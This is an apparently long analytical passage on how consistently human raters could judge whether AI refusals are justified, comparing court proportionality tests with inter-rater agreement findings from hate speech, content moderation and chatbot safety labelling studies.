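Jackson defends proportionality partly on the ground that it has given courts, notably in Canada, a stable framework for structured and transparent decisions. The face-veil decisions support the claim about transparency. Both bodies published their reasons, so anyone can see that they agreed about safety and disagreed about "living together", whereas the verdicts alone would have suggested total disagreement. This transparency may come partly from publishing reasons at all, which courts that use other tests also do. The claim about stability is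 harder to support from these cases, because a court can keep the same questions and still reach different answers. In *Animal Defenders*, the Court kept its familiar vocabulary but applied it to the rule as a whole, and upheld a ban much like the Swiss one.

Comparing courts that use different versions of the test could provide better evidence. Jackson contrasts the fixed sequence used in Canada, Germany and Israel with South Africa's approach, in which judges consider the factors together. If the sequence makes judges more consistent, South African judges should split more often on similar cases. However, the countries also differ in politics, judicial appointments and habits of dissent.

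Precedent is another source of consistency, but courts do not always follow their own. The British government told the Strasbourg court that Switzerland, Denmark and Norway allowed campaign groups to advertise because they felt bound by *VgT*, yet the Court ruled the other way in 2013. According to Bartels, Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal found that American justices who had dissented from a landmark decision followed it in later related cases only 12% of the time. Critics reply that this treats precedent too mechanically, and that a supreme court is free to depart from its own decisions. Lower courts have much less freedom. Raters, like lower-court judges, apply a standard that somebody else has set, so precedent may well work better for them than for supreme courts.

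Judges also hear from both sides. In *S.A.S.*, campaigners and academics relied on interviews with 27 women in Belgium and 32 in France, which suggested that women generally chose to wear the veil. The French government objected that the researchers had found participants through other participants, who were likely to share the same views. A rater who sees only a request and two responses has no opposing party to point out weak evidence.

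But argument can also make decisions less consistent. Bratza suspected that the result in *VgT* depended partly on how the parties had presented the case. Nobody had argued that the association was powerful enough to threaten a broadcaster's independence, so the judges had little reason to consider the danger from more powerful advertisers. If a developer gave raters a short argument for each response, every rater would need to see the same arguments. Otherwise, disagreements caused by the arguments could be mistaken for differences in the raters' judgement.

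Appeals make decisions more uniform by giving one court the final decision, but only when that court has authority over both decision-makers. Yaker had applied to Strasbourg before going to the UN. A single judge declared her application inadmissible about two months after *S.A.S.*, and no higher body could resolve the conflict that followed.

A labelling project can easily appoint a senior reviewer to decide disputed cases, but the final labels will then be only as consistent as that reviewer. Somebody would need to check the reviewer's consistency by giving them some cases twice. The reviewer would also miss many mistakes, because when two raters make the same mistake there is no dispute to review. Someone who loses in court usually knows it and has a reason to appeal, but the user and the council member never see the label, so they can't complain about it.

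## How far content moderation raters agree

Labeling refusals is more like a content moderator's job than a judge's. Moderators work through long queues and apply rules that other people wrote. Researchers who build datasets of hateful posts or unsafe chatbot replies hire people to do similar work, and many publish how closely their raters agreed.

### Hate speech and toxicity

The largest recent measurement is in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), for which 36 trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Three people labelled each tweet under Twitter's written policy on hateful conduct. Kappa was 0.50 on whether a tweet was hateful. Because only about 0.3% of tweets were hateful, this kappa mostly reflects agreement on that rare label. When one rater called a tweet hateful, another agreed roughly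 half the time.

The same raters had agreed more in training. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper from the project, says they practised on batches of 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets until alpha reached 0.7. Alpha could have fallen to 0.50 later even if they were just as careful. If each rater catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand, kappa is 0.86 when 30% of the posts are hateful but 0.66 when only 0.3% are, because false alarms make up a much larger share of the flags when hateful posts are rare. A developer who trains raters on a batch full of unjustified refusals should expect a similar drop on ordinary traffic.

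Smaller studies mostly found similar levels of agreement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), six crowd workers judged whether German TikTok comments mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether they portrayed immigrants negatively. Alpha was 0.49 on a pilot of 200 comments and 0.43 on 950 more. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), raters who could answer yes, no or unsure reached an alpha of 0.54 on English posts, 0.65 on Greek and 0.74 on French. Two raters in *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, gave the same answer 96% of the time, but alpha was only 0.56, another example of the prevalence problem.

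*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) had already reported very low agreement among six raters on German tweets about refugees, and Hakimi and colleagues give the alpha as 0.38. Agreement is even lower on vaguer questions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.27 for an older collection of social media comments rated for toxicity.

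Much of this disagreement is about severity. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalyzed HateXplain, a dataset whose raters could call a post hateful, offensive or neither, and found some disagreement on 48.7% of 15,383 posts. In 43% of the divided posts in the test set, every rater chose either "hateful" or "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad but differed over how bad. The TikTok raters likewise agreed more on whether a comment was about immigration (alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it was hostile (0.43 to 0.49). One would expect more agreement on a factual step of the proportionality test than on an evaluative one, though the gap here is smaller than that distinction might suggest.

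Agreement also depends on who is rating. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters gave identical answers on 62% of items. When a newcomer replaced one of them, that share fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in two thirds of the items, while the two remaining raters found it in 30% and 25%.

### Unsafe chatbot replies

Two studies of mental health chatbots, published within weeks of each other, reached nearly opposite results. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes aligning their standards, then scored 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies,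 ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and the pooled alpha was 0.15. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit disorder.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. The rating form had 30 concrete items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts.

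The form probably explains much of the difference, but all six clinicians also worked for the same company, and the researchers checked their agreement after every 30 conversations and gave feedback. The psychiatrists' figures may also overstate their disagreement. If most replies are about equally good, there is little real variation to detect, and an intraclass correlation will be low even when scores are close. On average, the psychiatrists' scores were only about half a point from their mean.

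Bentley's clinicians still sometimes disagreed sharply, and their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. The rubric makes this likely, since a single serious failing puts a reply in the worst category however good the rest of it is. Similarly, a refusal that fails one step of the proportionality test fails the whole test.

Broad questions to large groups produce low agreement here too. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* reports an alpha of 0.24 for a set of chatbot conversations from the DICES collection that 123 people each rated for safety. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces the question given to raters for another part of DICES, which was whether the chatbot's last response was unsafe "for any reason". Raters can also disagree about prompts. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), kappa was 0.55 when raters judged whether 225 prompts were harmful, but the researchers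 had chosen prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong.

### Refusals and preference labels

Raters agree very well on whether a reply is a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two raters sorted 100 replies into full compliance, partial compliance and refusal, and never disagreed. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) and *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also report high agreement on refusals. Raters agree less on preference labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two older datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with at least 10,000 pairs of AI responses.

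| What raters judged | Source | Raters per item | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance, partial compliance or refusal | *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 2 | 1.00 |
| Refusal or not | *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 2 | 0.95 |
| Refusal or not | *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration* | 2 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Real help or only cautious, partial help | *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration* | 2 | 0.49–0.61 |
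| Which response is better (MultiPref) | Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 0.27 |
| Which response is more helpful (HelpSteer2) | Zhang and colleagues | 3–5 | 0.39 |

The last two rows use a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements most, so they are not strictly comparable with the others, but the drop is too large for the formula alone to explain. The fourth row is relevant to response B, which withholds the council member's address but gives the office contact. Raters can easily tell that A refuses outright, but they may well disagree about whether B counts as help.

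Zhang and colleagues also examined why raters' preferences diverged. Among the divided pairs they classified, length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%, respectively. A rater applying the proportionality test would have no reason to consider either, so people would probably disagree less about refusals than these kappas suggest.

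Refusals caused some of the disagreement. In MultiPref, 20% of the pairs that divided raters compared two kinds of refusal, like A and B, and 5% compared a refusal with an answer, like A and C. These are shares of all the divided pairs, so the first figure may be higher only because pairs of refusals were more common in the dataset.

In the same study by Zhang and colleagues, reward models favoured one response about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when training included every rater's label. A reward model generalizes from other pairs, so it can learn a firm preference for, say, longer answers and apply it where raters are split. Such splits can be common. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that on MT-Bench, an older set of AI responses with 65 raters, two labels for the same response matched 53% of the time.

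### Why raters disagree

Careless labels are the easiest to reduce. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight people and kept the six who passed a qualification test. But attentive raters can also miss problems. Factual errors and garbled output in the responses contributed to 14% of the pairs that divided raters in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and some raters presumably didn't notice them.

Missing context is harder to fix. The disputed images in *AnimalFarm* tended to have ambiguous details, such as a choice of colour or an animal in clothes, while raters rarely disagreed about a noose or a slave market. Tonneau's raters had a kappa of 0.71 on adult content but only 0.25 on scams. Whether a tweet is a scam is a question of fact, but raters often can't answer it from the tweet alone. They could have the same problem when judging suitability and necessity. A rater who cannot check whether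 the council member's address is already public has to guess, and two raters may guess differently.

When raters disagree because the rules are unclear, the problem often looks like missing context. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a tweet that called for deporting "them all" and added a hashtag about building a wall. Two legally trained raters thought the motive wasn't necessarily racial. A third considered the political climate and the American border wall, and thought a prosecutor could bring charges. The instructions hadn't told them whether to take such background into account.

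Raters can sometimes clarify a vague rule by discussing how they apply it. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes raters in a Myanmar project who discussed their labels between rounds. Agreement within pairs rose from 69% to 93% by the fourth round. The raters may have come to understand the rule better or only picked up each other's habits.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists and found three distinct approaches, each starting with a different question: whether a reply could hurt someone, whether it would keep the person talking and looking for help, or whether it suited the person's culture. The researchers concluded that the disagreement was about values and that no better rubric would remove it.

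The study's clearest example of disagreement seems to combine two causes, an unclear rubric and a difference of opinion about the right standard. One scale asked how well a reply acknowledged the limits of AI. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 because they didn't remind the user that an AI had written them. The most lenient was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help. One sentence in the rubric could have settled which standard to use, and agreement would have risen sharply, but the two psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether that standard was right.

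### How much each cause contributes

Ordinary labels cannot show which of these causes is behind a disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves part of this formally. If each anonymous rater makes one forced choice, a 50–50 split could come from raters who all waver, from two camps with fixed views, or from raters who have no preference and pick at random. Collecting more labels of this kind would not distinguish between these cases.

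Repeated labels help. Let D(different) be the chance that two raters disagree about a pair of responses, and D(same) the chance that one rater, asked twice, gives two different answers. Then

D(different) − D(same) = τ / 2

where τ is the variance between raters in their average answer, with one response scored as +1 and the other as −1. Suppose labels on B against C split 60 to 40, so two raters disagree 48% of the time, and a rater who sees the pair again changes their answer 18% of the time. Lasting differences between raters then account for 30 of the 48 percentage points, and wavering for the other 18. To find out how many raters have no preference, a developer has to let them say so.

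The formula assumes that raters do not remember and repeat their first answer. A lasting difference may also not be one of values, since a rater can misread an instruction the same way every time. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, and few real datasets include repeat ratings by the same person. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported no known earlier hate speech project that had checked whether raters agreed with themselves.

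Most researchers have looked instead at who the raters are. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with a model that gives each rater and each text its own baseline. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic, such as age or gender, predicted ratings on its own, but combinations did. In one dataset, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

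Raters may still have differed in ways this result doesn't show. The individual baselines absorb stable differences between people, including any that background helped to cause, and the method deliberately shrinks weak effects towards zero. The result more plausibly means that age and gender are poor stand-ins for a person's opinions. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*. When they predicted individual toxicity ratings, demographics guessed from raters' survey answers worked about as well as real ones.

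Raters' demographics can have a small effect on labels on average but a large effect in a particular group. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets explained 92% of the variation in labels for sexism, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that a rater from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

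*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) breaks disagreement down more fully, into the difficulty of the item, the rater's general leaning, the fit between particular people's interpretations, and passing noise. All four appeared in its data. But a general leaning could come from values, upbringing or a misread instruction, and the breakdown does not separate these causes, which a developer would most like to know. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which presents a dataset of more than 2.5 million safety ratings, likewise says that separating sincere belief from error needs more work.

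### Raters' own views or a written policy

How much raters disagree depends heavily on what they think their job is. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, as in a survey, so disagreement is information about how their views differ. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply a belief that somebody else has written into a policy, and the labels can train a model to apply it consistently. Disagreement is then a sign that a rater has made a mistake or that the policy has a gap.

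To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

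The detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement. Some of the disagreement they removed may have come from different values rather than confusion, because people with quite different values can follow the same rule.

The third group's result is the most worrying, because those raters had an official-sounding question and a definition but agreed with each other no better than people giving their personal opinion. The four questions of the proportionality test, as courts word them, look much more like a short definition than like detailed guidelines. Raters who get only the four questions may fall back on their own views while believing they are applying a test.

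Later work supports the benefit of detailed rules but suggests that 0.78 is near the top of the range. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 on 10,193 tweets in three languages, which it credits to standard guidelines and training. Narrowing the question helps too. In *HateModerate* (2023), raters who checked a post against one specific rule agreed about 90% of the time. Tonneau's raters also had extensive guidelines but reached only 0.50 on tweets not selected for being about hate.

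Labels from two projects can also differ even when both projects have written definitions. *Explain the Flag* compared its new labels with the posts' existing ones and found that they generally matched poorly, partly because the older datasets had defined hate speech more narrowly or had focused on offensive language instead. High agreement within a team shows that its members applied the same rule, but other people might not consider that rule the right one.

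A developer who wants an assistant to treat users alike needs prescriptive labels, while someone who wants to know whether the public would accept the assistant's refusals needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues warn that failing to choose between the two produces data that is neither a proper survey of opinion nor a record of a single policy. Another advantage of their prescriptive approach is that anyone can read the guidelines and object to them.

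### Professional moderators and appeals

Large platforms, which need consistency at scale, have in effect taken balancing away from most of the people who label content. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper on an AI labelling model, they write black-and-white policies for frontline reviewers and mostly forbid them to use discretion. Only a tiny fraction of cases goes to teams who may consider the platform's wider priorities.

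There is little public evidence on how well the codes work. *Venire* (2024), a study of volunteer Reddit moderators, identifies only two studies that directly measured how often such moderators disagree. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) lists reasons why expert reviewers' accuracy varies, including quickly changing policies and cases where free speech competes with another concern.

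Appeals provide indirect evidence of how far raters agree. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million decisions that users appealed to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30% of them. Outside reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 disputes in which they saw the content and checked whether the platform had followed its own policies, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026).

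Neither figure measures how often two raters disagree. People appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and software makes many of the original decisions. The person who hears an appeal knows what the platform decided, so the second judgement isn't independent.

In hate speech cases, the Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave a post up and 45% of decisions to take one down. If the Centre were merely stricter than the platforms, it would have overturned hardly any removals. Reversals in both directions suggest that platforms apply their own rules unevenly, although the 45% figure is based on only 77 cases.

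### Whether these figures carry over to proportionality

Moderation raters usually decide whether something belongs in a category, which may be easier to agree on than whether a restriction is justified, the question in a proportionality test. When a platform bans slurs, its policy team has already weighed free expression against the harm, and the rater only has to recognize a slur. Raters applying a proportionality test have to do that weighing themselves at the balancing step.

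Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same item differently when asked whether it has a factual feature than when asked whether it breaks a rule based on that feature. Factual labels are therefore a poor substitute for judgments about rule violations. For example, a developer could not ask raters whether an address is private and treat "yes" as a judgment that withholding it was justified. The finding concerns which labels people choose, so it doesn't by itself show that they agree less about rules than about facts.

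A structured legal question may also be clearer than "toxic", which gives raters almost no guidance. In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), law students who applied legal definitions of hate speech had an alpha of 0.62, far above the 0.27 for toxicity. Korre's three legally trained raters agreed much less, with an average kappa of 0.43 under British law, 0.42 under Italian law and 0.19 under Greek law. But all 100 of their tweets came from the hateful part of an existing dataset, so there were no obviously harmless ones to agree on, and the raters had to judge from a few words whether a tweet would incite violence. Legal wording evidently doesn't guarantee agreement, and the choice of law can affect agreement as much as the choice of raters.

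Agreement may differ between the steps of the test. Suitability and necessity resemble policy labelling if the instructions say what counts as an alternative and which facts raters may look up. With detailed guidance, a kappa between 0.5 and 0.8 on those steps would be in line with the moderation studies. Balancing without such guidance is closer to asking for a personal view, where kappa is nearer 0.2. These figures are guesses from similar tasks, and a developer could replace them with measurements fairly cheaply. Three randomly assigned groups could label the same 200 refusals, the first giving its own view, the second using only the test's four questions, and the third using those questions with detailed guidelines and worked examples. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the questions alone improve agreement.

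## Whether splitting the test into steps makes people agree more

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned raters either to use the four steps or to judge each case as a whole, and then compared agreement within each group. The closest is the 2016 experiment reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, which collected both kinds of judgement from the same lawyers. It measured what influenced their verdicts, not how often they agreed, so it is only indirect evidence about agreement.

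### Sixteen versions of one military plan

In the summer of 2013, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 Israeli legal experts to judge a planned air strike on two members of Islamic Jihad, an armed group in Gaza. About half were master's students in law, and the rest worked in the public or private sector. The subject suited the question because Israel's Supreme Court had held in 2006 that such killings must pass every step of the proportionality test, whereas the law of war traditionally requires only balancing.

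Each expert read one of 16 versions, each pairing one of four goals with one of four levels of risk. The goal was to punish earlier rocket fire, to prevent rocket fire expected within 24 hours, to prevent it after a similar attack had killed three people, or to prevent it by killing the commanders in charge. The targets were in a car in Gaza City with no mention of capture, in the same situation but with capture impossible, in a car in an unpopulated area, or on a motorcycle there.

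The experts then answered five questions. Four were yes-or-no questions about the steps: whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan was "adequate and effective", whether it was a practical way to achieve the goal with minimal infringements of human rights, and whether the advantage was in proportion to the infringement. For the fifth, they rated how proportional the plan was overall, on a scale from 1 to 6.

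The researchers derived three verdicts from these answers. The balancing verdict used only the fourth question. The four-step verdict was a pass only if the expert answered yes to all four questions. The overall verdict was a pass if the rating was 4 or higher.

The verdicts changed with the facts in the expected direction. Approval was 20.0 percentage points higher when the strike would prevent an attack than when it would punish one, and 23.7 points higher when the car was outside the city. Adding that capture was impossible raised approval by 13.6 points, which was marginally significant. The death toll of the earlier attack, the seniority of the targets and the switch to a motorcycle made no significant difference. The death toll result is surprising, but the researchers suggest that readers may have known how random rocket fire is, and so did not expect one attack to predict the next.

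Approval varied more with politics than with any single fact. With the facts held constant, it was 90.9% among hawks (the Israeli right), 78.1% in the centre and 52.1% among doves (the left). Women were also much less likely to approve than men with the same politics. These are correlations, because nobody can assign politics at random.

Yet the facts shifted hawks' and doves' judgments by about the same amount, even though their baseline views differed. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* treats this as a sign that incommensurability is less of a problem in practice than critics suggest. That seems right, but people can agree on which facts make a plan better and still disagree about when it is good enough.

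This pattern suggests that raters with different politics might agree more on some preference labels than on others. Hawks and doves would probably rank two strike plans in the same order, so these raters might also agree that B, which withholds the council member's address but gives the office contact, is better than A, the flat refusal. But C gives the address, which removes the restriction altogether. Choosing between B and C is therefore more like deciding whether to strike at all, which is where hawks and doves differed.

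### What requiring all four steps changed

The article's figures for the drop in approval are inconsistent. It reports that approval fell 24.0 points, from 75.9% on balancing alone to 45.2% when the plan had to pass all four steps, but a 24.0-point drop would leave 51.9%. The regression table supports the 24-point drop, since requiring all four steps lowered the log-odds of approval (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 1.09, which takes 75.9% down to about 51%. The 45.2% therefore looks like a mistake, and the true figure is probably about 52%.

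Some drop was inevitable, because everyone who passed the plan on all four steps had also passed it on balancing. The researchers were more interested in whether the full test would make verdicts depend more on facts and less on politics. The last three columns of this table, calculated from the article's regressions, show how much the log-odds of approval changed with each one-level improvement in the goal, each one-level reduction in risk, and each move of one point towards the dovish end of a five-point political scale:

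| Verdict based on | Approval | Better goal | Lower risk | More dovish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing question alone | 75.9% | +0.52 | +0.80 | −1.02 |
| All four steps | about 52% | +0.37 | +0.60 | −1.29 |
| Overall rating | 80.3% | +0.29 | +0.70 | −1.43 |

The researchers predicted that the full test would do better than balancing alone on both counts, but it did slightly worse on both. Those differences were not significant at the usual 5% level, so the safest reading is that the extra steps made no difference. The overall rating was significantly less responsive to the goal and significantly more political than the balancing question. The four-step verdict and the overall rating look similar, but the article doesn't test the difference between them directly.

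Approval was about 28 points higher on the overall rating than on the four-step verdict. More than a quarter of the experts therefore seem to have called the plan proportionate overall just after failing it on at least one step. They were trained lawyers, and their Supreme Court had said that a plan must pass every step. A developer who asks raters the four questions and then for an overall verdict could easily get the same result. It would be safer to calculate the verdict from the four answers, or to decide openly that a plan can fail a step and still be proportionate.

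These approval rates also give a rough idea of agreement. If the experts' answers were independent, two of them would agree 63% of the time on balancing, 50% on the four-step verdict and 68% on the overall rating. Real agreement between people who read the same version would probably be higher, because they would be judging the same facts. Still, the four-step verdict has the lowest figure, which fits the earlier calculation that extra steps can lower raw agreement by bringing the pass rate closer to one half.

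The study's alpha of 0.866 measures how consistent each expert's three verdicts were with one another, not how much the experts agreed. Those verdicts were bound to be fairly consistent, because the balancing answer is part of the four-step verdict.

The main weakness is that every expert answered every question in the same order. They had already considered all four steps when they gave an overall rating, so that rating does not show how they would have judged the plan without the steps. If the steps make people more careful, the overall rating may already reflect some of that care, hiding the difference between judging with and without the steps. The researchers raise a related worry that experts who saw only the balancing question might have been more reluctant to approve. They also note that politics may matter unusually strongly in counter-terrorism in Israel, and requests for a council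 member's address would presumably provoke less feeling.

### Whether the lawyers kept the steps apart

Steps can help only if people answer them as separate questions. The study's online appendix, *Empirical Analysis of Proportionality Judgment*, tests this by checking which facts changed which answers. A better goal should affect the answer on legitimate aim but not the answer on suitability, for example. The effects are again changes in log-odds:

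| Step | Better goal | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | +0.66 | −0.01 |
| Suitability | +0.18 | +0.39 |
| Necessity | +0.23 | +0.59 |
| Balancing | +0.46 | +0.74 |

On the whole, the experts separated the steps rather than giving one overall impression four times. The risk to bystanders had no effect on whether they thought the goal was worthy, and both kinds of fact affected balancing, as they should. The effects of the goal on suitability and necessity were not significant at the 5% level.

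The results for the necessity step are less reassuring. The most relevant fact for this step is whether the army could have captured the men instead, but telling people that capture was impossible had no significant effect on their necessity answers. It did significantly raise approval on balancing. Moving the targets out of the city had a large effect on necessity answers, although location has more to do with how much harm the strike would do than with whether there was an alternative.

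The wording may explain this result. The question asked about "minimal infringements of human rights" and never mentioned alternatives, so experts could reasonably have answered by considering how many bystanders might die. Many may have assumed from the start that capture in Gaza City was unrealistic, in which case the extra sentence gave them no new information. The estimate is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a fairly large effect.

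Something similar may have happened at the suitability step. Experts were more likely to call the plan "adequate and effective" when the car was outside the city, although the number of people nearby has little to do with whether a missile hits its target. The appendix lists this as an expected result. But on a strict definition of suitability, concern about bystanders seems to have affected a factual answer, perhaps because "adequate" can also mean "acceptable". For refusals, it would be clearer to ask "Would withholding this address make it harder to find the council member's home?" than to ask whether withholding it is an adequate measure.

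Judges also mix the steps. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a comparison of courts in Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa. Several left steps undecided, or carried on after a measure had already failed a step. In most of the six countries, the typical measure that courts struck down had failed both necessity and balancing. The researchers think mixing the steps is often good practice, since flaws found at one step can inform the next. That may be true for a court that publishes its reasons, but a rater who only ticks boxes leaves no record of how one answer affected another, so four failures might represent a single objection.

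### Which step people apply

Concentrating on one step can change the outcome. In *Necessity or balancing*, Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) compared necessity and balancing, each of which is the main step in some countries. In the first two of their three studies, 440 and 474 lay people read an explanation of proportionality based on necessity, balancing, both or suitability, or read no explanation. They then rated how well the doctrine protects rights. Those who read about necessity tended to give the highest ratings. The balancing explanation led to higher ratings than no explanation, but no higher than the suitability explanation.

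The third study is more relevant to labelling because the participants made a decision. In it, 322 practising lawyers and law students considered a proposed change to the law that set public safety against suspects' due process rights. Some had to analyse it in terms of necessity and others in terms of balancing, and all had to explain their reasoning in writing. Those who applied necessity rejected the proposal more often than those who applied balancing.

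One likely reason is that a lawyer who looks for a milder alternative can nearly always find one. Balancing starts from the proposal as it stands, and public safety weighs heavily. If raters behave the same way, they will mark more refusals as unjustified when the instructions stress necessity and accept more when the instructions stress balancing.

Steiner and colleagues compared one step with another, not steps with an overall judgement, so their result does not show that splitting the test increases agreement. It does show how a loosely worded test could reduce agreement. If the instructions list four steps without giving their relative weights, one rater may concentrate on necessity and another on balancing. They would then disagree even if they had the same values and knew the same facts.

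In the experiment by van Aaken and Sarel, slanted wording swayed students more than judges, although both groups carried out the same analysis. The steps alone were evidently not enough to protect the students, so the judges' resistance is not clear evidence that structure helps.

### Hate speech law in smaller questions

The best evidence for splitting comes from a different area of law, hate speech. European Union law requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or national origin. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, turned this rule into yes-or-no questions. Raters decide whether a post is about a group or one of its members, whether the law protects that group, and whether the post incites hatred or violence. A post counts as punishable if it targets a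 protected group and incites hatred or violence.

The researchers first tried the method on 156 invented German posts. One group of lay raters read the relevant section of the German criminal code and decided directly whether each post was punishable. Another group answered the smaller questions, and the researchers worked out the verdict from their answers. The raters who used the statute agreed very little with each other. Those who answered the smaller questions agreed more, both with each other and with public prosecutors who had judged the same posts.

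This is close to the comparison that proportionality research lacks, but it may not isolate the effect of splitting the test. Zufall and colleagues' guidelines also define the legal terms, using decisions by German courts. They explain, for example, that incitement has to go beyond rejection or contempt. The second set of raters therefore probably had clearer definitions as well as smaller questions, and either could have raised agreement. Clear definitions can raise agreement a lot without any splitting, as the experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. The prosecutors also agreed well without using the questions.

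Two lay raters then labelled a larger set of 1,000 posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them in the same way:

| What they decided | Kappa, two lay raters | Kappa, each lay rater with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Which group the post mentions | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.67 |
| Whether it targets a relevant group | 0.53 | 0.52 and 0.70 |
| Whether it incites violence | 0.56 | 0.64 and 0.74 |
| Whether it incites hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 and 0.00 |
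| Whether it incites either | 0.56 | 0.69 and 0.52 |
| Whether it is punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 and 0.37 |

The researchers conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. This disagreement appears in the question about hatred, because deciding whether a post creates or intensifies a hostile attitude takes more judgement than recognizing a call to burn down a mosque. It can't fully explain the low figure in the last row, because the verdict follows automatically from the earlier answers and requires no further interpretation. Kappa more likely fell there because errors on either question carry over into the verdict, and because only about 4% of the posts were punishable, which makes kappa sensitive to a few disagreements.

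The three legally trained raters in the study by Korre and colleagues applied whole statutes. Under British and Italian law, they agreed about as well as these lay raters did on the verdict, but they agreed less well under Greek law. Two of the three agreed with each other much more, reaching a kappa of 0.59 under Italian law and 0.61 under British law. So agreement depended heavily on the choice of raters, even when everyone had the same undivided question. The two studies also used different posts, with very different shares of punishable ones, so comparing them can't show how much splitting the test affected agreement. Applying whole statutes was also slow, and the raters needed about ten hours to judge 100 tweets under the three laws, including three hours of reading.

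Unlike the proportionality test, the hate speech questions include no balancing. European lawmakers and German judges had already decided when preventing discrimination outweighs free speech, and wrote the result into the definitions. The raters only had to check whether a post met those definitions. The method therefore supports splitting a legal rule into smaller questions once somebody else has done the weighing, but it offers no evidence that splitting helps people do the weighing themselves.

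### When splitting should help

A natural explanation for these results is that splitting helps when the smaller questions are about facts or definitions, and does little when raters disagree about the final weighing. Suppose two raters disagree about B because one has assumed that the council member's address is already public. Answering a separate question about suitability makes both of them check, and the disagreement disappears. Now suppose both know that the address is private and that a small share of the people who ask for it are dangerous, but one would accept that risk for the sake of the protest and the other would not. They will give the same answers to the first three questions and different answers to the fourth, so they will still disagree, as they would have without the steps.

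In *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*, Habernal, Faber and colleagues (2023) measured how well people agree on a task that is mostly recognition. Six law students marked the types of argument in 373 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and some of the labels were steps of the proportionality test. Agreement, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha designed for passages of text, was about 0.7 in the first round. After the team discussed the disagreements and revised the guidelines, alpha was mostly above 0.8.

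This is strong agreement, but it covers all the argument types together, and more than half the marked passages belonged to a single type that is not a step of the test. Only 25 of the 15,205 passages concerned suitability. Necessity and balancing had to share a label because the Court doesn't strictly separate them. The students were also deciding only whether a passage discussed a step, so two of them could agree that a paragraph was about necessity and still disagree about whether the measure was necessary.

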